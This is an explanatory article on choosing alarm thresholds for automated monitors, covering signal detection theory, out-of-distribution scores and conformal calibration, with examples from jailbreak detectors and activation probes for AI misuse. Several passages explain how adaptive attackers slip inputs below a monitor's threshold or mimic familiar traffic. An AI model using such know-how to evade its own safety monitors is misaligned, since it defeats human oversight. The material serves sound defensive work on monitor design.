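# Setting alarm thresholds for automated monitors that meet unfamiliar inputs

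## Misses, false alarms and how a threshold trades them

An automated monitor checks each input or action in a stream and either raises an alarm, blocks it or lets it pass. Examples include spam filters, smoke detectors, baggage scanners and the classifiers that check requests to AI chatbots. Most monitors reduce the evidence about an input to a single score and respond when the score exceeds a fixed value, the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also makes the monitor respond to more harmless inputs. In the 1950s, engineers and mathematicians worked out how to set the threshold when one knows what threats look like, how common they are and how much harm each kind of error does. The threshold is harder to set for inputs about which nobody knows these things.

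*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal activity as the model runs. The classifier produces a harm score between 0 and 1 at every token (a word or piece of a word) and flags the session the first time a score exceeds the alert threshold.

A monitor's decision about an input has four possible outcomes. If the input is a threat, the monitor either flags it (a hit) or lets it pass (a miss). If the input is harmless, the monitor either flags it (a false alarm) or lets it pass (a correct rejection). Two numbers are enough to describe performance: the hit rate, which is the share of threats flagged, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless inputs flagged. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate.

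### Two curves and a line

Errors occur because threats and harmless inputs can produce the same score. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with invented figures for eye pressure as a test for glaucoma. Readings below 10 always come from healthy eyes and those above 40 from diseased ones, but readings in between can come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 20 or above finds 90% of the diseased eyes but also flags half of the healthy ones. Raising the cutoff to 35 flags almost none of the healthy eyes but misses more than half of the diseased ones.

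Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical treatment of this situation. In its simplest version, the scores of harmless inputs form one bell curve, the scores of threats form a second bell curve of the same width further to the right, and the two overlap. The threshold is a vertical line across them. The hit rate is the share of the area under the threat curve that lies to the right of the line, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the harmless curve. Moving the line raises or lowers both rates together.

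The monitor's sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It does not depend on where the threshold is set. One can calculate it from observed results as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies this formula to language models deciding when to act. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy works through a case in which an observer detects 47 of 60 signals and also reports a signal on 21 of 60 blank trials. The rates are 78% and 35%, the z values are 0.78 and −0.39, and d′ is 1.17.

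A hit rate alone is therefore nearly worthless as a measure of quality, because lowering the threshold raises it. A fair comparison holds the false-alarm rate constant. Alfano and colleagues did this by setting their classifier and a rival monitor, a second language model reading the text, to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. Their classifier then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test data, and the rival caught 72.7%. If both monitors keep to the 5% limit on new data, that gap is a difference in sensitivity. A monitor's threshold can also change while its sensitivity stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that language models overseeing other systems' work will reject more of it, including more correct work, when they see a longer record of the steps taken, without necessarily becoming worse at telling flawed work from sound. If only the threshold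 has changed, the remedy would be to move it back rather than to build a better detector.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which engineers first used to assess radar in the Second World War. A very high threshold puts the monitor in the lower left corner, where it flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the monitor moves along a bowed line to the upper right corner, where it flags everything. Greater sensitivity bends the curve further towards the upper left. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, and it runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect separation. The threshold sets the monitor's position on its curve, but the curve doesn't show which position is best.

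### Deriving the best threshold

For that one needs costs and a base rate, the share of all inputs that are real threats. Take a single input with a given score, and let q be the probability, in light of that score, that it is a threat. Responding is a mistake only if the input is harmless, so the expected cost of responding is (1 − q) × the cost of a false alarm. Letting it pass is a mistake only if it is a threat, so the expected cost of that is q × the cost of a miss. Responding is cheaper when

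q / (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.

Designers do not usually know q. What they have, from test data, is the height of each curve at that score: how often threats produce it and how often harmless inputs do. The ratio of the two heights is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this input is a threat equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds before anyone examined it, which are p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate. Substitute this into the inequality, move the base rate to the other side, and the rule is to respond when

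likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), give a version that also includes the benefits of correct decisions, and credit the result to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. The shorter version above accounts for those benefits by measuring each error's cost relative to getting the same case right. The likelihood ratio at the threshold equals the slope of the ROC curve at the corresponding point, so the formula also identifies a point on the curve.

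When the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio rises with the score, so a rule about likelihood ratios becomes a rule about scores. Landy shows that the best threshold is then d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ standard deviations above the average harmless score, where β is the right-hand side of the inequality. He points out that airport baggage screeners face conflicting demands. A missed bomb is a catastrophe and a false alarm only leads to a bag search, which calls for a low threshold, but bombs are also extremely rare, which calls for a high one.

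### A worked example

Suppose that a monitor has a d′ of 2, one input in 1,000 is a threat, and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. Then β is 999 × 1/100, or about 10, and the threshold is 1 + 2.30/2, or 2.15. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the rarity of threats almost exactly offsets the greater harm of a miss, so β is about 1 and the threshold falls to 1.0, midway between the curves. Now suppose the monitor meets a threat that its designers never tested, with an average score only 0.5 above the harmless average.

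| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Familiar threats caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Unfamiliar threats caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 31% |

The best available threshold in the first row, 2.15, misses more than half of the familiar threats because threats are rare and a lower threshold would raise too many false alarms. Suppose a million inputs include 1,000 familiar threats, and each miss counts as much as 100 false alarms. At 2.15 the monitor misses about 560 of the threats and raises about 15,700 false alarms, which together are as bad as about 72,000 false alarms. Having no monitor would be as bad as 100,000. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 would catch about 840 of the threats instead of 440, but it would raise about 158,000 false alarms and bring the total to about 174,000, which is worse than having no monitor.

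The last column is more worrying. At the stricter setting, the monitor misses 19 out of 20 of the new threats, even though neither the monitor nor its false-alarm rate has changed. A designer who knows only that some threats resemble harmless traffic can't tell whether to raise or lower the threshold. If every threat were of the new kind, with a d′ of 0.5, and a miss were as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the formula would put the threshold at about 0.25, well below where it was. If a miss were only as bad as 100 false alarms, the formula would put the threshold at 4.85, so high that the monitor would almost never respond, because trying to catch threats that look so ordinary would do more harm than the threats themselves.

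### Thresholds set by habit

The formula is old and simple, but Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, argued that people in many important fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. His two main examples were blood tests for HIV and inspections for cracks in aircraft.

The HIV tests measured a continuous quantity, optical density, and each manufacturer chose the value that counted as positive. Swets and colleagues found no published reasons for these choices. Two of the tests were equally accurate, but one had a hit rate of 95% and flagged 17% of uninfected samples, while the other had a hit rate of 92% and flagged 5%. Manufacturers had originally set the thresholds to screen donated blood, where a false alarm means discarding a pint of uninfected blood. The thresholds did not change when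 clinics began to use the tests on people, for whom a false alarm means fright and further testing. The thresholds were also the same across populations whose estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If misses and false alarms are considered equally bad, that difference alone should move the likelihood ratio required for a positive result from about 3,000 to nearly 1.

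The medical details are out of date, because by October 2000 the same three authors were reporting that better confirmatory tests had made false positive diagnoses rare. The case is still an excellent example of reusing a threshold for a different job without examining it.

The aircraft data come from a 1970s US Air Force study called "Have Cracks, Will Travel". The Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, a method that uses induced electric currents to find flaws. Each technician's results give one point on an ROC graph. The points covered almost the whole usable area, with false-alarm rates from zero to nearly 100%. Swets and colleagues interpreted this as a total lack of control over thresholds. Some of the scatter came from differences in accuracy, because average accuracy varied between bases from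 excellent to barely better than guessing. Still, the technicians clearly had no common standard for how much evidence they needed to report a crack.

According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate and did not mention false alarms, and manufacturers were willing to comply. A manufacturer can meet such a specification with a poor sensor by setting a low threshold. The resulting systems gave so many false warnings that officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly.

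Someone still has to judge how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and the analysis makes that judgement explicit. An operator who leaves the threshold at 1.0 in the example above is treating one miss as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms, even if nobody has said so or asked who bears the harm. Some current practice is close to what Swets wanted. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers choose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in benign traffic unrelated to hacking. The weights serve the same purpose as the right-hand side of the formula, which combines rarity and the harm from each kind of error into one ratio.

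### Inputs outside the training data

All of this assumes that the inputs a monitor meets in use resemble those on which its designers trained and tested it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this the closed-world assumption. An unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", input breaks this assumption because it falls outside the categories or conditions of the training data. A monitor might detect such inputs by computing a novelty score, but that is a separate problem from setting the threshold. How an input is unfamiliar determines which parts of the formula can no longer be used to set the threshold.

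An unfamiliar input may belong to a new category. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle shown to a vision system that has no concept of one. Or the category may be familiar but the conditions changed, as when the same system is used at night. The two can vary independently, so an unknown object in the dark is unfamiliar in both ways. Deliberate manipulation is harder to classify. Yang and colleagues place adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered to fool a model, under changed conditions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, instead treat them as a source of errors inside the training distribution, because the alterations can be imperceptible to people. When setting a threshold, it is better to treat manipulation separately,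 whatever the input looks like, because someone has selected the input for the score it will get.

Dario and colleagues, whose test case is a system that finds runways in images taken during landing, stress that a model can process some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones. When an input is unfamiliar, the designer no longer has grounds for trusting the score, but the score may still be right.

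For a new category of threat, the numerator of the likelihood ratio is unknown, because nobody has measured how often such threats produce a given score. They might even score lower than harmless inputs, in which case no threshold on that score would help. The base rate is also unknown, since nobody has records of threats that have not yet been recognised. The harm from a miss may be uncertain too, because it depends on what the threat turns out to be. The score curve for harmless inputs is still usable, as long as the harmless traffic has not also acquired new categories.

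Changed conditions can make both the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio wrong, even if the base rate and how bad each kind of error is barely change. Suppose that in the worked example fog or a new sensor raises every score by one standard deviation. Sensitivity is still 2, but at a threshold of 2.15 the false-alarm rate rises from 1.6% to about 12%. In a real case of this, Kramár and colleagues found that classifiers trained on short prompts did not generalize well to long ones, and that one existing design flagged too many harmless inputs when prompts were long.

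When attackers adapt to a monitor, the distribution of scores for harmless inputs stays the same, but the distribution for attacks comes to depend on the threshold. An attacker who can try repeatedly will keep whichever version scores below the threshold, so a hit rate measured before deployment describes attackers who were not yet trying to evade that monitor. The base rate can also change, since attackers may well return more often to a system that lets them through. Kramár and colleagues report that their improved classifiers did not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence.

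## How a monitor measures that an input is unfamiliar

A designer can't estimate the numerator of the likelihood ratio for a new kind of threat, but still has plenty of familiar inputs. A novelty score uses these to estimate how much a new input differs from the training data, and the monitor flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold. Most research is on image classifiers, and most scores belong to one of three families.

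The scores use outputs from different stages of a classifier. The network first turns an image into a long list of numbers, called its features. A final layer converts the features into one number per known class, called a logit. A high logit is evidence for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class k is p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

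### Three families of score

The simplest novelty score is one minus the highest class probability:

novelty = 1 − max_k p_k.

The score is close to 0 when the classifier strongly favours one class and rises as the probability spreads over several. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that it still competes with newer scores but fails in two common situations. The first is when a familiar image is ambiguous. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, show several objects, and the score barely separated these from images of unknown classes (an AUROC, or area under the ROC curve, of about 0.6). The second is when an unfamiliar image gets a confident wrong label. A network that has learned only to tell cars from trucks may label a dog a truck with high confidence, because its training did not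 require it to learn what dogs look like.

The energy score works on the logits before softmax:

novelty = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

Large logits make the energy score low. In a classifier with three classes, the logits (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) give the same highest probability, 0.79, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Their energy scores are −2.2 and −12.2, so the first input counts as much more novel. But the logits (1.14, 1.14, 1.14), which leave the classifier completely undecided, also give an energy score of −2.2, although their highest probability is only 0.33.

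*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the average gap between the highest logit and the others, and reports better results than with either older score. In the example the gaps are 2, 2 and 0, so this score, like softmax, does not change when a constant is added to every logit. All these scores also have the problem of the dog and the truck, since they use only what the classifier learned in order to separate its known classes.

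The third family measures distance from the training data, usually in the space of features. Write f(x) for the features of input x, μ_c for the average features of class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how familiar features vary together. The Mahalanobis score is

novelty = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance from an input's feature vector, f(x), to the nearest class centre, after rescaling each direction by how much familiar inputs vary along it. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance ‖f(x) − f(x₍k₎)‖, where x₍k₎ is the k-th closest training example. The nearest-neighbour score does not assume that each class forms one rounded cluster, but the monitor has to store the training features and search them.

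Distance can identify an unfamiliar input only if its features differ from those of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped. Irrelevant features also make the score less accurate. When the researchers used the unknown images to select the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions that suited one set of unknowns made the score worse on others, so a designer who has not seen the unknown inputs cannot make that selection.

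There is no easy fix. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and gave it an extra "anything else" class with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign but failed on hamsters and mice. Detection improved slowly with model size. On the hardest test, a classifier using features from the study's largest model, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, still fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC, even though it was trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images.

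The best score is again a likelihood ratio, the density of unknown inputs divided by the density of familiar ones. A novelty score uses only the denominator, so a perfect statistical description of the familiar data would not be enough either. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score based on how rare a value is among familiar inputs treats −2 and +2 alike. Yet if both kinds of input are equally common, a value of −2 is about 400 times more likely to be familiar than unknown, and +2 is about seven times more likely to be unknown than familiar.

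### Why a high AUROC does not locate the threshold

Researchers usually compare novelty scores by AUROC, with unfamiliar inputs taking the place of threats. They also report the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. Many papers call this figure FPR@95, for "false positive rate", because they treat familiar inputs as the positives. For a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs, it is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found other papers using the same name for the reverse quantity, so readers have to check the definition before comparing numbers.

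Across 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that monitors using logit-based scores accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average at that setting. *TERMon* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI on small devices, uses a stricter limit of 1% false alarms. A Mahalanobis detector using only eight summary features flagged 4.9% of photographs of house numbers (a dataset called SVHN) shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The new monitor flagged 13.6%. Some ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures are hard for the network and produce outputs as uncertain as those for house numbers, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging those pictures lets most house numbers through. Eight features is very few, and larger monitors can do better, but a 1% limit is reasonable for a busy system.

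Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show what happens when an operator must choose one threshold for every kind of unfamiliar input. Their models are old, but the difficulty does not depend on the model. The table gives their results for ODIN, a refinement of the highest-probability score, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The last column uses a threshold tuned on CIFAR-100, a separate set of unfamiliar images.

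| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Accepted when 5% of familiar images are flagged | Accepted when 19.6% of familiar images are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects) | 99.1% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 50.9% | 17.0% |

Half of the house numbers pass the monitor at the usual threshold, even though the AUROC is 90%. The AUROC combines results from all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would tolerate. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show where on the scale the familiar inputs end. Even a perfect AUROC means only that some threshold separates these two datasets, and an operator facing unknown inputs cannot look up that threshold.

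Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore propose the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC). With scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, one plots the false-alarm rate against the threshold, plots the miss rate against the threshold on the same axes, and averages the areas under the two curves:

AUTC = (area under false-alarm curve + area under miss curve) / 2.

A detector that gives every familiar input 0 and every unfamiliar input 1 gets an AUTC of 0, and a random one gets 0.5. Two hypothetical detectors both have a perfect AUROC, but their AUTCs are 0.05 and 0.43. The first leaves a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar scores, so an operator can misplace the threshold considerably without causing errors. With the second, a small shift in either direction causes errors.

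AUTC is useful for spotting fragile thresholds, but it does not determine which threshold to use. It weights false alarms and missed unfamiliar inputs equally, and stretching the scale of the scores changes its value. In the researchers' tests on Tiny ImageNet, SNGP had a better (lower) AUTC than ODIN, 0.26 against 0.34. But when 5% of familiar images were flagged, SNGP accepted 14% of the unfamiliar ones and ODIN accepted only 4%, so an operator bound to that false-alarm rate should prefer ODIN. The researchers recommend reporting errors at a fixed threshold alongside the AUTC, and choosing that threshold without looking at the unfamiliar inputs in the final test.

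### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The methods described so far detect departures from the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that monitors should detect the system's errors instead, because a monitor exists to stop them. They define a model's scope as the inputs it answers correctly, and ask monitors to detect inputs outside it. One advantage is that errors are easier to identify than departures from the training data. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. Anyone with the correct labels can count those errors, but nobody can say at which step the images left the training distribution.

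In their main experiment, they simulated a perfect novelty detector, one that rejects all unfamiliar images and accepts all familiar ones, on 27 datasets with two networks. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because networks also make errors on familiar images. It did worse when changed conditions or deliberate manipulation made the images unfamiliar, and it also rejected many of these images that the network classified correctly.

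The 7% figure depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a classifier is right on 94% of familiar inputs, and 1% of its inputs belong to new classes. Out of 10,000 inputs, it makes 100 errors on new classes and 594 on familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch only the 100 errors on new classes, or 14% of the total.

The runway-detection experiment by Dario and colleagues shows how the two distinctions combine. Their novelty monitor checks four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and flags any image whose values fall outside the training set's usual range. The experiment used 2,212 synthetic landing images.

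| | Model located the runway correctly | Model erred |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepted the image as familiar | 64.8% | 16.1% |
| Monitor flagged the image as unfamiliar | 15.0% | 4.1% |

The model erred on 21% of the flagged images and 20% of the accepted ones, so in ordinary conditions, unfamiliarity in this sense barely helped predict errors. The model erred on 38% of the images flagged by a second monitor, which looked for unusual patterns in the model's internal outputs. Using both monitors together with a check on the aircraft's position caught about half of all errors, but also rejected correct results on 31% of the images.

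When Dario and colleagues corrupted the images, the ranking of the two monitors reversed. Under the heaviest noise, the model erred on 82% of images. The novelty monitor rejected every image, while the monitor of internal outputs caught only about 6% of the errors because the noise had disturbed the signals it relied on. This is the best argument for keeping a novelty monitor that works independently of the model. However, the same monitor also rejected practically every image under the mildest noise, when the model was right on 68%.

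For a monitor that looks for threats, unfamiliarity and danger are even less closely related. A harmless request from a new kind of user is unfamiliar, and an attack that imitates ordinary traffic may look entirely familiar. How much an error matters also depends on its consequences.

Newer work supports the claim that which method looks best depends on the target. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) ranked 14 methods by how well they detect novelty and by how well they identify avoidable error, meaning error beyond what the best possible predictor would make. They estimated the unavoidable error using CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about fifty people. On these images the two rankings hardly agreed, with correlations of 0.18 for unknowns that resembled the familiar images and 0.04 for those that did not. The rankings agreed better on a task of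 estimating ages from faces, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47. Avoidable error is narrower than Guérin's target, which counts every wrong answer, but on CIFAR-10 ranking the methods by how well they reduce total error gave nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.96).

Li and colleagues seem to take the opposite view, since they want scores to measure novelty and criticize existing ones for measuring the classifier's uncertainty instead. The two criticisms are compatible. A novelty detector should not flag a photograph just because it contains several objects, but a monitor of errors may have good reason to. Li and colleagues also accept that under mild changes, such as a different hospital's scanner, a system should often handle the input rather than flag it. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on outliers, a popular way to improve novelty detection, lowered its accuracy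 by over 10 points under changed conditions.

Papers define unfamiliar inputs in different ways. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) labels test inputs "out-of-distribution" when the model's error exceeds a cutoff, so it defines novelty as large error. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" for inputs that fail to activate the internal features the model relies on, whether or not the model's answer is right. For language models, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) leaves some kinds of failure out of a monitor's training, then counts how many of those failures it catches at a low false-alarm rate on safe conversations. The paper uses its own monitors, trained on deliberately narrow data, because it is hard to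 find inputs that are truly new to existing monitors.

### Unknown objects that a detector mislabels or ignores

An object detector has to find things in an image as well as name them, so it can fail on an unknown object in two ways. It can give the object a known label, or it can miss the object entirely. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindMeIfYouCan* that the usual tests measure only mislabelling. A detector discards every candidate below a confidence threshold, and only the remaining candidates receive a novelty score, so a camel on the road that the detector misses never receives one.

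In one standard test, a detector trained on driving scenes produced no detections in 59% of the images of unknown objects, so published AUROC figures for that test covered only the other 41%. Montoya and colleagues built a new benchmark that counts ignored objects. On it, existing methods correctly identified about 14% of unknown objects that resembled known ones, such as a fox when the detector knows dogs. For the least similar objects, the figure was about 3% with scores based on the detector's outputs and about 9% with scores based on its features.

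Objects that resembled known classes were easier to detect but more likely to get a known label, while strange ones mostly went undetected. AUROC did not differ clearly between the groups. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would leave more candidates to score for novelty, so an operator of such a system has two thresholds to set. Setting the detector's threshold too high can prevent objects from being scored for novelty at all.

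### What theory says is possible

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical answer to whether a better method could overcome these failures and eventually handle every unknown. It defines detection as learnable if a single procedure, trained only on familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the performance of the best available detector as the number of examples grows. The procedure must do this for every combination of familiar and unknown data that the designer considers possible.

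No procedure can reliably tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if the designer makes no assumptions about what either might be. One reason is that the same input might come from either source. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unknown inputs never overlap. A finite training set always leaves gaps, and a new input in a gap could be a familiar kind that the sample missed or something foreign. The proofs that detection can be learned rely on restrictions, for example that only finitely many distributions of familiar data are possible and that these meet a further compatibility condition. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their theorems concern guarantees across all the allowed cases, so a monitor may still work well against the unknowns it actually meets.

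Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disprove a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. They show that detection may not be learnable even when familiar and unknown inputs don't overlap and the procedure can use as many examples as it needs. But detection becomes learnable if every unknown input lies more than some fixed distance τ from all familiar ones. Their procedure then amounts to accepting an input within τ of a training example and rejecting any other. No unknown input lies that close to a training example, and with enough examples almost every familiar input does.

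A nearest-neighbour novelty score measures the distance from an input to the closest familiar example, and the monitor raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a threshold τ. The monitor is guaranteed to catch every unfamiliar input only if all of them lie farther than τ from the familiar data. The designer therefore has to know in advance how close unfamiliar inputs can come, and cannot learn this from familiar data alone. An attacker who can make an input resemble familiar ones has a strong incentive to reduce that distance.

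## Setting a threshold without examples of the unknown

Designers who have no examples of the unknown usually set the threshold from familiar inputs alone. They run the monitor on a sample of harmless inputs and place the threshold so that 95% or 99% of the scores fall below it. Designers can use this quantile rule without knowing how harmful each kind of error is, how common threats are or what they look like. The rule fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5% or 1%, but it doesn't show how many threats the monitor will miss.

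In the worked example with two bell curves, the 95% rule puts the threshold at 1.64. The monitor catches 64% of the familiar threats but only 13% of the new ones. The new threats' average score is 0.5 above the harmless average. Under a 99% rule, the monitor catches 37% of the familiar threats and 3% of the new ones. With one threat per 1,000 inputs, a threshold of 1.64 is best for the familiar threats only if a miss is as bad as about 275 false alarms.

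In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) show that the miss rate can vary widely between sets of unfamiliar images. They tested an accurate ImageNet classifier using a refined Mahalanobis score with the 95% rule. The same threshold let through 5.8% of one set, 21.2% of a set of textures and 65.0% of a set the researchers had built themselves. That last set consists of 655 pictures that ImageNet's makers had put into one of its 1,000 classes by mistake, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labelled as an electric ray. These are deliberately hard cases, so 65% is not a typical miss rate. But an operator who had tested the monitor only on the first set would not have known that the rate could be so high.

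### Conformal p-values

A threshold taken from a finite sample gives only roughly the intended false-alarm rate. Conformal p-values correct for the size of the sample. The designer holds back n harmless inputs from training, called the calibration set, and compares each new input with them. For scores that rise with novelty, the formula that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse becomes

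p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

Suppose there are 999 calibration inputs and 4 of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p = 5/1000, or 0.005. A monitor that flags every input with p ≤ 0.01 flags this one, and on average it flags at most 1% of harmless inputs.

The proof uses a ranking by score of 1,000 inputs, made up of the 999 calibration inputs and a new harmless one. If the new input comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. It gets a p-value of 0.01 or less only if it is among the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1000. Ties can only raise the p-value.

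The argument holds whatever the shape of the score curve, and even if the score is useless. A monitor that assigned scores at random would still flag 1% of harmless inputs, but it would also flag only 1% of threats. The chance that an input with a p-value of 0.005 is harmless depends on the base rate and on how often threats get such scores, so it need not be 0.5%.

The 1% limit holds only on average across all the calibration sets a designer might have drawn, and a designer has just one. With 999 calibration inputs, nearly half of the possible sets give a long-run false-alarm rate above 1%, and about one in 40 gives a rate above 1.7%. Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that keep the false-alarm rate for a designer's own calibration set within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. These stricter p-values can catch fewer outliers.

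Operators face another difficulty when they pool evidence from many inputs to test whether a batch contains anything unusual. All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, so an unlucky set distorts them together. Bates and colleagues calculate the effect for Fisher's combination test, a standard way to pool p-values. When the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, a test meant to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean batches does so on about 20%.

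An operator may prefer to limit false alarms as a share of all alarms. For a batch of m inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q / m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. With conformal p-values, false alarms then make up at most a share q of the alarms, on average over calibration sets. But detecting rare threats this way requires a very large calibration set. In a batch of 1,000 inputs with q set at 10%, a threat can be flagged on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.0001, but the smallest p-value possible with 999 calibration inputs is 0.001. With this calibration set, the procedure flags either no inputs or at least ten, so it misses a lone threat, however high its score, unless at least nine harmless inputs also get very low p-values.

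### When harmless inputs change

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration inputs and the new harmless input does not change the probability of any outcome. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. A new sensor or a new group of users can violate it, and the formula does not detect when that happens.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chat model produce content it would normally refuse. They set each threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied it to prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. For one detector, the false-alarm rate on a collection called ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On a second collection of user prompts, 19 of the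 20 combinations of detector and chat model exceeded 5%. With a sample of 200, chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. Setting the threshold on 200 prompts from ToxicChat instead also gave fewer false alarms, so the main problem was the kind of prompt.

Recalibrating that detector on user prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also showed how much of the earlier hit rate had come from an accidentally low threshold. On one chat model, the average hit rate across twelve families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. For one family, the detector caught 11% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, a jump nobody could have found by looking only at harmless prompts.

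### What a designer has to assume about unknown threats

To call any threshold the best one, a designer must assume a distribution for unknown inputs, which gives the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Designers commonly assume, often without saying so, that unknown inputs are spread evenly over the space of possible inputs. The numerator is then constant, and the best rule is to flag any input that is sufficiently rare among familiar ones. *PACO* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this uniform distribution in a system that sorts a stream of images into known and newly discovered classes.

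If the designer assumes that unknown values are spread evenly, the threshold depends on the range and measurement chosen. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, unknown values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the base rate and the relative harm of misses and false alarms cancel out. The best rule flags values more than 2.04 from 0, with a false alarm rate of 4.2%. If the unknown values are spread from −20 to 20 instead, the cutoff moves to 2.35 and the false alarm rate falls to 1.9%, even though the designer has learned nothing new about familiar inputs. The choice of measurement matters because squares whose sides are spread evenly between 1 and 10 don't have areas spread evenly between 1 and 100. An even spread also puts very few unknowns close to familiar inputs, where hard ones such as the mislabelled ImageNet pictures lie.

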